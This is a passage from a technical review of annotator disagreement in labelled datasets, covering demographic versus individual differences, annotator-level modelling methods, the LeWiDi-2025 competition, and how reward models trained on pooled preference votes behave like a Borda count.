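Every test annotator also had an output layer trained on their own votes, so this experiment shows only that groups add little to a model already trained on the individual's votes. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested annotators who were not in the training data. They combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 US annotators from five datasets, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model, on the text alone or on the text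 with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an annotator identifier, or both.

Demographic attributes improved predictions on all five tasks for new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, but annotator identifiers improved them much more, and adding attributes to identifiers gave no further gain. For new annotators, attributes made almost no difference. The model had apparently used the attributes to identify individual annotators. Its gains came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. Predictions for annotators with common combinations did not improve consistently.

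This is the best evidence that individual differences dominate in these tasks, but it doesn't rule out differences between group averages. The study scored whether the model chose the right rating, and a difference like the one in the ten-comment example would leave the most likely rating unchanged. Scoring the predicted probabilities would be more sensitive to such differences.

Other results are mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Fleisig and others in which demographics helped more than identifiers, and identifiers did worse than text alone. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that sends each text through different subnetworks depending on the annotator and their demographics. On Kumar and others' ratings, the network had the lowest error in every demographic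 group, although only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and test data. But one of the weaker models also received both identifiers and demographics, so the comparison is better evidence for the network's design than for the value of demographic information.

Several studies find little difference between annotators of different genders. Orlikowski and colleagues report that Biester and others (2022) found no significant gender differences on four tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings are consistent with this result.

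### Chatbot safety

The DICES chatbot safety ratings, described earlier, come from 123 people who judged the same 350 conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) designed the data for comparing groups, so they recruited similar numbers of people from each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

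Because every rater judged every conversation, differences between groups can't come from differences in what they rated. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a person mentions looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The history of lynching is an obvious explanation, but Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations some gaps this large would appear by chance.

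To test this systematically, Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with a related set, for a total of 252 raters from the US and India and 1,340 conversations. Their models accounted for differences among raters and among conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem.

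These combinations added little to the model's overall fit. Rater and conversation effects alone explained 58.8% of the variance. Adding demographics and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%, and it stayed at 60.4% when the combinations were added. Age had the strongest single demographic effect in the paper, but its direction is unclear because the text says older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, while a figure caption says they gave fewer "unsafe" ones. The paper also highlights an effect of education among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them.

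In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used a different test on the 104 raters, dividing the agreement among a group's members by the agreement between members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the ratio each time. They kept each rater's 350 judgements together, so the test accounts for some raters being stricter than others.

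Neither age nor gender alone gave a significant result. The ratio was 1.14 for Latine raters and 1.26 for the nine White men, but only the result for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The same test found more group differences in offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in eight world regions. The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with people outside it was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, all significant after correction. The absolute differences are modest. On the alpha scale, agreement was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between them and everyone else.

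A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a group has its own perspective. If everyone shares one view but one group makes fewer careless mistakes, its members will agree with each other more than with outsiders. In that case, their agreement with outsiders should also be unusually high. For raters from sub-Saharan Africa, agreement with outsiders was slightly lower than under random grouping, which fits a shared regional view better, although this difference wasn't significant.

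Group differences can also affect which AI systems seem acceptable as judges. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model preserves the signal that human annotators share. On DICES, four models passed when the test drew annotators from the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latine raters. A model has more chances to fail in 13 tests than in one, but Latine raters had also stood out before correction in Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis.

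### When a difference depends on the text

A group may react differently only to certain texts, and a model with one effect per group would hide this by averaging over all texts. Maurer and colleagues therefore analysed annotator characteristics together with the wording of each text. They used four English datasets on offensive, toxic or hateful language, with over 205,000 ratings from more than 8,000 people. They considered up to 19 annotator characteristics, more than 300 linguistic features (such as the number of slurs), and the interactions between them.

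With up to 5,264 possible effects, some would look important by chance. To counter this, the statistical model pulls small and uncertain effects towards zero. It also includes effects for individual annotators and items. An effect "survives" if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 90% probability under the model, excludes zero.

The first analysis compared POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings with a separate hate speech dataset. No annotator characteristic had a surviving effect on its own in either dataset. Linguistic features accounted for 5 of the 7 surviving effects in POPQUORN and 11 of the 15 in the hate speech dataset. The only effect that survived in both was the number of words with negative sentiment.

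Some characteristics did matter in combination. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, older annotators tended to give lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative and higher ratings if they were liberal, a difference that averaging over politics would hide. Another surviving effect linked Hindu annotators to texts with many non-standard words, but Maurer and colleagues traced it to which annotators happened to receive those texts.

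To simulate new annotators judging the same items, they next randomly split the annotators of D3CODE, the worldwide offensiveness data described above, into two halves with similar demographics and fitted the model to each. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. Only one annotator characteristic survived on its own in both: "care", a questionnaire score for how much someone values protecting vulnerable people. Around 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between wording and annotator characteristics. For example, women may rate texts containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive.

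The other half of the effects may still be real. If an effect has a 50% chance of surviving in a sample of this size, it will often survive in one sample and narrowly miss in the other. Comparing the sizes of the estimates would test replication better than counting the effects that survive. Still, anyone who had collected only one of these samples would have reported many patterns that the other didn't confirm.

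Finally, Maurer and colleagues fitted the model to three separate parts of Kumar and others' data to simulate new annotators and new items together. Only two characteristics were retained in all three fits: whether a person was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are opinions about the particular comment, so they are closer to a second label than to a trait of the annotator. No demographic attribute was retained on its own in all three. However, each part was small relative to the whole dataset, so the analysis could have missed modest effects.

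Other research suggests that groups matter most when the text is about them. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goyal and others in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other people did. Maurer and colleagues cite Sap and others (2022), who found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) reports better toxicity predictions on two datasets from a model that takes both the annotator's group and the group the text targets. Kumar and others asked about toxicity in general, which may be one reason group layers didn't help there.

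### Estimating a separate answer for each group

A dataset builder with good reason to expect group differences may want each group's answer without its members' mistakes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends the Dawid and Skene approach by giving every item one true label per group instead of a single one. Each annotator gives their group's label with probability θ, their reliability, and otherwise answers according to a personal habit that ignores the item. The paper calls this "spamming", whether or not it is deliberate. The algorithm estimates the labels, reliabilities and habits together.

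Suppose there are two equally likely labels and an unreliable answer is a coin flip. If an annotator with θ = 0.8 calls a comment offensive, the probability that this is their group's label is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. For an annotator with θ = 0.2, it is 0.6. If two annotators from the group, both with θ = 0.8, call the comment offensive, the probability rises to 0.99.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 500 items, five votes per item, and 150 annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and other single-answer methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and still did well for the majority. Its reliability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method with one answer per item.

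The minority's labels were still less accurate than the majority's. With five votes per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items have no minority vote. NUTMEG fills these gaps using items on which the other group gave the same answer. It also overestimates how often the groups disagree when they rarely disagree, and underestimates it when they nearly always disagree.

These simulations share NUTMEG's assumptions that the groups are known in advance and that all reliable members of a group give the same answer. Real groups contain sincere disagreement, which NUTMEG treats as unreliability. In the ten-comment example, it would probably infer the same labels for both groups and count the strict members of each as unreliable. NUTMEG is therefore unsuitable for testing whether differences follow groups. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally, and suggest that clusters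 of annotators who vote alike could replace demographic groups.

### What the evidence supports for each task

The evidence favours different choices for different judgements.

| Judgement | Do differences follow groups? |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of texts about a particular group | Often, especially between that group and others |
| Offensiveness across world regions | Yes, but the regional patterns are modest |
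| General toxicity, offensiveness, sentiment or intimacy among US annotators | Individual differences matter much more |
| Politeness among US annotators | Probably by education and age, pending a model with annotator effects |
| Chatbot safety by race and gender combined | Undecided, with as few as four raters in a group |

For texts about a particular group, a dataset builder should recruit enough annotators from that group to report their votes separately. For general toxicity or sentiment, annotator IDs are more useful than demographic data, and a model given only a person's age, gender, race and education has little basis for predicting that person's label.

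POPQUORN's standard errors, with annotator effects included, give a rough estimate of how many people a group comparison needs. If each person rates 50 comments, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference on the five-point scale requires about 125 people per group. With 23 people per group, the number of Black raters in DICES, the difference would have to be nearly half a point for the same chance of detection.

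## Keeping annotators in the data and the model

For most of the judgements covered so far, individual differences matter more than group membership. A dataset builder who wants to predict people's answers therefore has good reason to keep the individual votes. Several kinds of model can use them. Each gives a probability q<sub>a</sub>(k | x) that annotator a will choose label k for text x, and averaging over annotators returns a soft label:

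q(k | x) = Σ w<sub>a</sub> q<sub>a</sub>(k | x)

The weights w<sub>a</sub> add up to 1. Equal weights describe the whole annotator pool, while weights of 1/5 for five people and 0 for everyone else describe how that panel would vote.

The individual predictions also keep the links between a person's answers to different items, which soft labels lose. We can estimate the share of people who would call both of two comments offensive by multiplying each person's two probabilities and averaging the products across people. This assumes that each person's two answers are independent given those probabilities.

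The methods differ in how they represent the annotator. In the table, h(x) is a shared network's numerical representation of the text, and f is a network that also receives information about the annotator.

| Method | Prediction for annotator a | Data needed | How to get a soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output head per annotator | softmax(W<sub>a</sub>h(x) + b<sub>a</sub>) | Identifiers and many votes per person | Average over heads |
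| Annotator embeddings | softmax(f(x, e<sub>a</sub>)), where e<sub>a</sub> is a learned vector | Identifiers and a few dozen votes per person | Average over people |
| Past labels in a prompt | A language model's answer, given x and examples of a's labels | Identifiers and about ten votes per person | Average over people |
| Demographic conditioning | softmax(f(x, d<sub>a</sub>)), where d<sub>a</sub> lists a's attributes | Demographics, but no identifiers | Average over profiles, weighted by population share |
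| Clusters | softmax(W<sub>c</sub>h(x) + b<sub>c</sub>), where c is a's cluster | Identifiers, and often items that people share | Average over clusters, weighted by size |

### Output heads and embeddings

Davani and colleagues gave each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared text encoder. The loss for a text adds up the errors on the votes it actually received:

−Σ log q<sub>a</sub>(y<sub>a</sub> | x), summed over the annotators who labelled x

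The loss is computed only on the votes cast, all of which help train the encoder. On the Gab Hate Corpus, the majority vote of the 18 heads matched the annotators' majority label with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training 18 separate models gave only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts. Training took 22 minutes with the 18 heads, compared with 21 for the majority-label model and 158 for the separate models.

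Per-annotator heads work poorly for raters with few labels. In GoEmotions, 29 of the 82 raters had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and raters marked fear in 1.6% of cases on average, so some heads had no positive examples. The heads beat majority-label training on two of six emotions. Without those 29 raters, they did better on four of six, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

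Disagreement among the heads tracked disagreement among the annotators better than standard measures of model confidence did. But Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement without predicting anyone's vote, and it did about as well on the Gab data. Someone who only wants to flag contested posts therefore doesn't need a head for each annotator.

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the heads with embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers. The model adds the annotator's embedding to its representation of the text, with a weight that depends on both. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT language model in predicting individual votes, first for annotators in the training data and then for new ones.

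| Task | Votes per person | Known people: text only | Known people: with embedding | New people: text only | New people: with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 60 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Emotion | 2,361 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 133 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Inference | 24 | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 41 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

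Embeddings helped even when each person had cast only a few dozen votes, but only for people the model had trained on. Adding the annotator's code to the text as ordinary words lowered accuracy on all five tasks.

Deng and colleagues tried a second vector, the average of learned vectors for the labels a person gave to other texts. This average depends only on how often someone uses each label, so it would be identical for a person who objects to comments 1 and 2 and a person who objects to comments 2 and 3. Yet on the sentiment data it raised accuracy to 62.9%, more than the annotator's own vector did. Much of this gain probably comes from people's general habits with the rating scale, not from different views of particular texts.

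Demographic conditioning makes the same prediction for everyone with the same recorded attributes. It is the only method in the table that can make a distinct prediction for a new person who hasn't labelled anything. But as described earlier, Orlikowski and colleagues found that attributes made almost no difference for new annotators.

### What LeWiDi-2025 showed

The LeWiDi-2025 competition is the broadest comparison of these methods. Leonardelli and colleagues asked teams to predict soft labels, individual votes or both on four datasets.

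| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Votes per person | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in replies | 7,036 | 872 | about 37 | 1 to 6 |
| Irony on social media, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | about 186 | yes or no |
| Paraphrases | 500 | 4 | 500 | −5 to 5 |
| Inference (VariErr, first round) | 500 | 4 | about 480 | three, with several allowed |

Leonardelli and colleagues report that 15 teams submitted predictions, although the leaderboard lists 13 teams and two baselines. The top three teams overall each predicted individual annotators' votes and combined these predictions into a soft label.

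Sorensen and Choi won the competition with the system described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025). They trained a language model first on more than 40 datasets with varied answers, including coin flips, baby names and individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, and then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, they filled the prompt with as many of that annotator's past labels as would fit. Including these past labels produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. The first round of training helped only with irony.

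The runners-up used language models without further training. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past labels and asked for that person's label on a new item. They compared two ways of choosing the examples: by similarity to the new item, or to reflect how often the annotator used each label. The second method gave slightly better soft labels for sarcasm, and the two were nearly equal for irony. The models they tested could imitate personal habits. One paraphrase annotator often gave unrelated questions a 0 where others gave negative scores, and the models did the same when predicting that person's ratings.

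The third team, twinhter, trained a BERT model on every text-annotator pair. The table compares the three teams' errors on individual votes with those of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrases | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
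| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

On irony, only the winner did significantly better than this baseline, with 29 errors per 100 votes instead of 32. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data has more annotators and fewer votes from each, yet several teams clearly beat its baseline. The largest gains came on the two datasets with only four annotators, but the top three teams on these also used the annotators' written explanations, which few datasets include, and each test set had only 50 items.

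We can't conclude from the rankings that good soft labels require annotator-level predictions. The team PromotionGo tied for first place on irony soft labels without using annotator features (a Manhattan distance of 0.428, against 0.422 for Opt-ICL). It trained directly on the Manhattan distance, added translated and reworded texts, and averaged several models. On the inference data, the team Uncertain Mis(Takes) tied for first by generating 128 explanations per item and measuring how much they conflicted. Two other teams used annotator identifiers but did worse than the most-frequent baseline on soft labels for both sarcasm and irony.

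How a team combines its predictions can matter too. Ignatev and colleagues came joint second at predicting individual irony votes but only joint sixth at predicting irony soft labels. Their models gave one definite label per person. Counting definite labels can turn shared doubt into a unanimous soft label, as in Collins and colleagues' example of annotators who are each 51% sure. This may be one reason the team's models often predicted unanimity where annotators disagreed. In one case, a post recalled what old Indian coins could buy, and someone replied, "How old are you?" Most of the annotators found the reply ironic, though it looks like a plain question.

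Every annotator in the LeWiDi-2025 test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore show how well systems predict these annotators' labels on new items, but not how well they would predict the labels of annotators absent from the training data.

### When soft labels work better

Predicting each annotator's label can also make the soft label worse. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) studied unstated links between sentences, such as a cause that the writer could have marked with "because". For each item, ten crowd workers each chose a connecting phrase that fitted between two sentences. The researchers grouped the answers into either 5 or 17 types of relation and trained the same language model, RoBERTa, in several ways. In the last row, the soft-label model's most probable label is used as its prediction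 for every worker.

| Measure | 5 types: soft labels | 5 types: embeddings | 17 types: soft labels | 17 types: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy against vote shares | 1.34 | 1.40 | 2.27 | 2.95 |
| Manhattan distance from vote shares | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| Accuracy on individual votes | 46% | 84% | 29% | 44% |

With 5 types, embeddings were competitive with soft labels at predicting the distribution. With 17, they did worse on every measure of the distribution, and on Manhattan distance they did worse than even a model trained on majority labels (1.13). Embeddings still predicted individual votes best. Separate heads were poor at this, with 34% accuracy for 5 types and 10% for 17.

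The comparison slightly favours embeddings, because Yung and colleagues averaged the predictions for the ten people who had voted on each item, while the soft-label model had no information about who voted. The accuracy of 84% is also surprisingly high. In the repeated-labelling studies described earlier, people matched their own previous answers only about three-quarters of the time. To reach 84% with annotators like that, a model would have to predict nearly everyone's usual answer on nearly every new item.

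Yung and colleagues attribute the poor results with 17 relation types to workers' inconsistency on hard items. The model did well at predicting two workers who steadily preferred one type of relation, but badly with two others who often answered "no relation", apparently when they found an item too hard. Lack of data seems a less likely cause, since accuracy was almost the same for workers with an average of 93 training labels (43%) and those with 540 (44%).

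The researchers also examined 300 labels that three workers had given to the same 100 items. They classed 31% of the labels as disagreements due to real ambiguity, about twice the 15% they classed as due to the difficulty of the task. They classed another 11% as errors and 8% as due to the task's design. The other 35% matched at least one other worker's label. Nobody labelled the same item twice, so the researchers could only infer inconsistency from reading the answers.

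Overconfidence may be part of the problem. Assigning all 17 types equal probability would give a cross-entropy of ln 17, or 2.83, better than the 2.95 from embeddings. If a worker's answers are unpredictable, a good model should spread its probability over several labels. Calibration might therefore close some of the gap, though Yung and colleagues didn't test it.

### Clusters from voting behaviour

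Clustering is a compromise between modelling everyone separately and relying on demographic groups. Vitsakis and colleagues used it to look for the conflicting minorities that they argue soft labels hide. In their data, 784 people judged media bias and 398 judged statements about global warming. They trained a model to predict each person's label without using demographics, then clustered its internal representations and compared the clusters with annotators' politics and education. They counted a cluster as matching a group if its make-up differed from the whole dataset's by at least 10%.

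| Dataset | Clusters | Matching a political group | Matching an educational group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media bias | 19 | 7 (37%) | 4 (21%) |
| Global warming | 15 | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) |

One global warming cluster was about two-thirds Republican, compared with 21% of all annotators, and highly educated people were also overrepresented in it. This is the kind of minority within a minority that Vitsakis and colleagues were looking for. But most clusters didn't match a political or educational group as closely, and the paper doesn't compare them with random clusters to show how many matches would occur by chance.

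The 19 clusters don't show that there were 19 perspectives, because the search covered only 2 to 19 clusters, and half of the 36 combinations of model and settings using K-means, the main clustering method, reached that maximum. A wider range might have yielded more clusters. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters itself, found between 3 and 862. With one model, it found 862 clusters in the media bias data and 407 in the global warming data, each close to the number of annotators, so those clusters may simply separate individuals.

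The clusters also group pairs of texts and annotators rather than whole people, so one person's judgements can fall into several clusters, and a cluster may form around a topic. Testing for lasting perspectives would require grouping each person's judgements and checking whether the groups predict votes on new texts.

*Beyond Majority Voting* clusters annotators directly, using only anonymous identifiers. It measures each pair's agreement on the items both have labelled, using Cohen's kappa or, where annotators can choose several labels, the overlap between their choices. It then groups annotators with high agreement into three or five clusters, takes the majority label within each cluster, and trains a model to predict each cluster's labels.

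The study covers 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, but it compares clusters with individual annotators on only 15. In most of the others, the same few people had labelled every item, so each person formed their own cluster. With a shared encoder, clusters did better than individual heads on 11 of the 15. Combining votes helps when some people contribute few labels. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, for instance, one annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another 676.

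However, the study scores every model against the majority label, so it doesn't test whether clusters preserve minority views. Some of its gains over majority-label training also look inflated, because the majority-label models for two languages had probably failed to learn the task. On Nigerian Pidgin, the majority-label model had an F1 score of 23.5, compared with 71.8 for clusters. Always answering "negative" would score about 23.7. On Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5, exactly what it would get by always answering "neutral".

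If three clusters contain 60, 20 and 20 annotators, a majority vote among the clusters' predictions lets the 40 annotators in the two smaller clusters outvote the 60 in the largest. Weighting each cluster's prediction by its size avoids this and gives the soft label for the whole pool.

### What it costs to keep annotators

Computing time is the smallest drawback of keeping annotators in the model. Giving each annotator a head or embedding on a shared encoder avoids the excessive memory and time that *Beyond Majority Voting* attributes to training a separate model for each annotator. Prompting a large language model takes more computation because each predicted vote requires its own request.

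Privacy is a more serious concern. Deng and colleagues argue that their method protects annotators because it uses anonymous codes and doesn't need demographics. But a code still links all of a person's answers, and hundreds of judgements about race, religion or elections can reveal a lot about someone's beliefs. Demographics add to the risk, especially in a small panel. One hate speech dataset that Deng and colleagues use has only six annotators and records whether each is a Muslim immigrant. Someone who knew that an acquaintance had taken part might recognise the acquaintance's record.

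Dataset builders can reduce these risks by giving each person a new random code for every dataset, publishing broad age bands instead of exact ages, and releasing demographics only to researchers who agree to conditions. They should also tell annotators before the work starts that their answers will stay linked. Vitsakis and colleagues also warn that people could use methods for finding minority views to remove those views from a dataset.

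Annotator-level labels are also less useful if each person labels only a few items. Embeddings and prompts can work with dozens of votes or fewer, because the model can learn from similar texts. Clustering annotators by agreement is possible only if they have labelled the same items. In LeWiDi's sarcasm data, two randomly chosen annotators share an average of about 0.15 items, so at least five pairs in six share none. A dataset builder can plan for this by giving everyone a common set of items before assigning the rest at random.

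A model has no head or embedding for a new user. A system can start with the pool's average prediction, which is a soft label, and then ask the user to label about ten examples to include in its prompt. Ignatev and colleagues' results suggest that ten examples can be enough to capture some habits, but the people whose labels they predicted were doing the same annotation task as before. These studies don't test whether ten labels are enough for users of a real product.

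### Choosing what to keep

The right choice depends on what the labels are for and what the tests in the previous two sections reveal about the disagreement.

| Use | What the tests show | Train on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the correct answer | A correct answer exists, and mistakes explain most disagreement | Hard labels, after correction |
| Predicting how the pool will split, or finding contested items | Any result, once mistakes are removed | Soft labels |
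| Making one decision per item at the lowest average cost | Any result, once mistakes are removed | Soft labels |
| Comparing or serving known groups | Groups differ by more than individual variation explains | A separate distribution for each group |
| Comparing or serving known groups | Individuals differ, but groups don't clearly differ | Annotator-level labels |
| Predicting a particular person's judgement | People are consistent with themselves but differ from each other | Annotator-level labels |
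| Predicting a particular person's judgement | People often change their own answers | Soft labels, until clearer items or instructions make answers more stable |
| Finding people whom a policy repeatedly overrules | Stable differences exist, whether or not they follow groups | Annotator-level labels, with clusters as a summary |

The table covers training, but storage is a separate decision. A dataset builder who hasn't yet run the tests should keep annotator-level labels privately, because most of the tests require them and every other form in the table can be computed from them. If privacy rules out publishing them, the builder can release soft labels with vote counts, add group distributions where the groups are large enough, and report how often annotators gave the same label when they saw an item again.

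## Pooled votes in preference data for language models

Chatbot developers also train their models on human votes. An annotator usually sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, so each item is a pair of answers. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the pair's soft label is (0.6, 0.4).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these votes to train a reward model, which gives every answer one score. The reward model therefore has to turn votes on pairs into a single ranking, even when people rank the answers differently. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

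### From votes to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the vote share from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 0.41 predicts 60% of the votes for the higher-scored response, and a lead of 1 predicts 73%. The training loss, averaged over the votes, is the soft-label cross-entropy described earlier.

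Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Pair | Actual vote share | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest score, although A beats B by 60 to 40, because the scores follow the order of total wins. The vote shares add up to 1.4 for B (0.4 + 1), 1.2 for A (0.6 + 0.6) and 0.4 for C. The gradient on a score is the prediction minus the target. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero for each answer, so its predicted wins must equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

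The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of the vote against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models trained on pooled preferences follow it. Their proof assumes that developers sample pairs uniformly and that each answer can have any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

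The winner can depend on an answer that nobody would choose. Everyone prefers B to C, but A would come first if C were removed. Adding three near-copies of A would also give A more total wins than B. If developers instead replace each pair's votes with the majority label, A wins both of its contests and comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this.

Small differences in score can greatly change how often the chatbot gives each answer. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies an answer's original probability by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is its score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If A and B start out equally likely, β is 10 and B scores 0.3 higher, B becomes about 20 times as likely as A.

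### Is B the wrong winner?

B is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Whether B is better on average depends on how strongly people feel, which the votes don't record. Suppose people rate their satisfaction out of 10.

| | 60% of people | 40% of people | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority nearly indifferent between A and B | A 10, B 9, C 0 | B 10, C 9, A 0 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
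| Majority strongly prefers A | A 10, B 1, C 0 | B 10, C 9, A 8 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

Both populations cast the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to rank that information low, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

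The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, and A would come first with 1.2.

### Two separate losses

Pooling votes removes the record of which annotator preferred which answer. Giving each answer a single score can then lose some of the information in the pooled vote shares. Either loss can occur without the other.

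In the example above, if everyone ranks the answers consistently, we can work out from the vote shares how many people hold each ranking. Everyone puts B above C, so the 60% who put A above B must also put A above C. Only 60% put A above C, so the other 40% rank A last, and nobody ranks it between B and C. But the scores do not correctly reproduce any of the three vote shares.

Suppose half the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so giving all three answers equal scores reproduces the votes exactly. But the votes would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though everyone's second choice would then be A instead of B.

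Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the vote shares only if the odds multiply across pairs. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 for each pair, so the odds of A beating C must be 2.25, which corresponds to a 69% share. If the actual share is 60%, no set of scores fits all three pairs, even though the majority consistently ranks A above B and B above C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a measure of this mismatch that is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model fits.

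Otherwise, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, training finds the scores whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the vote shares, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often. In the 60/40 example, A and B tie if people compare them twice as often as each of the other pairs. If people compare them more often than that, A comes first. The ranking of the answers therefore depends partly on how the developers chose the pairs.

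### Giving each answer a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models, which represent disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another gives a probability to each of several possible scores. The second version can reproduce the 60/40 example exactly by giving B a score of 2, C a score of 1, and A a score of 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. But like a soft label, this version can't show whether the people who dislike A also dislike some other answer.

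The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The models weren't told which criterion applied. For the mean-and-variance model, r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution, was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower r² on the combined data revealed that the pooled votes followed conflicting criteria.

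Using the spread can also make a reward model less likely to score harmful answers above safe ones. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The version with several possible scores did so 32% of the time when they used its average score, but 13% when they used the bottom of its range. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

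Other methods drop the single score. Halpern and colleagues describe sets of reward models that together reproduce the vote shares. In the 60/40 example, two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 would be enough. Halpern and colleagues also describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on the predicted vote shares to find the answers that do best against any alternative. Without other constraints, it would select A, since A beats both others.

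### Can two-way choices reveal hidden groups?

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that collecting more votes can fail to reveal groups with different preferences, even with infinitely many people, if each person makes only one choice between two answers. Suppose half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared which answer they got.

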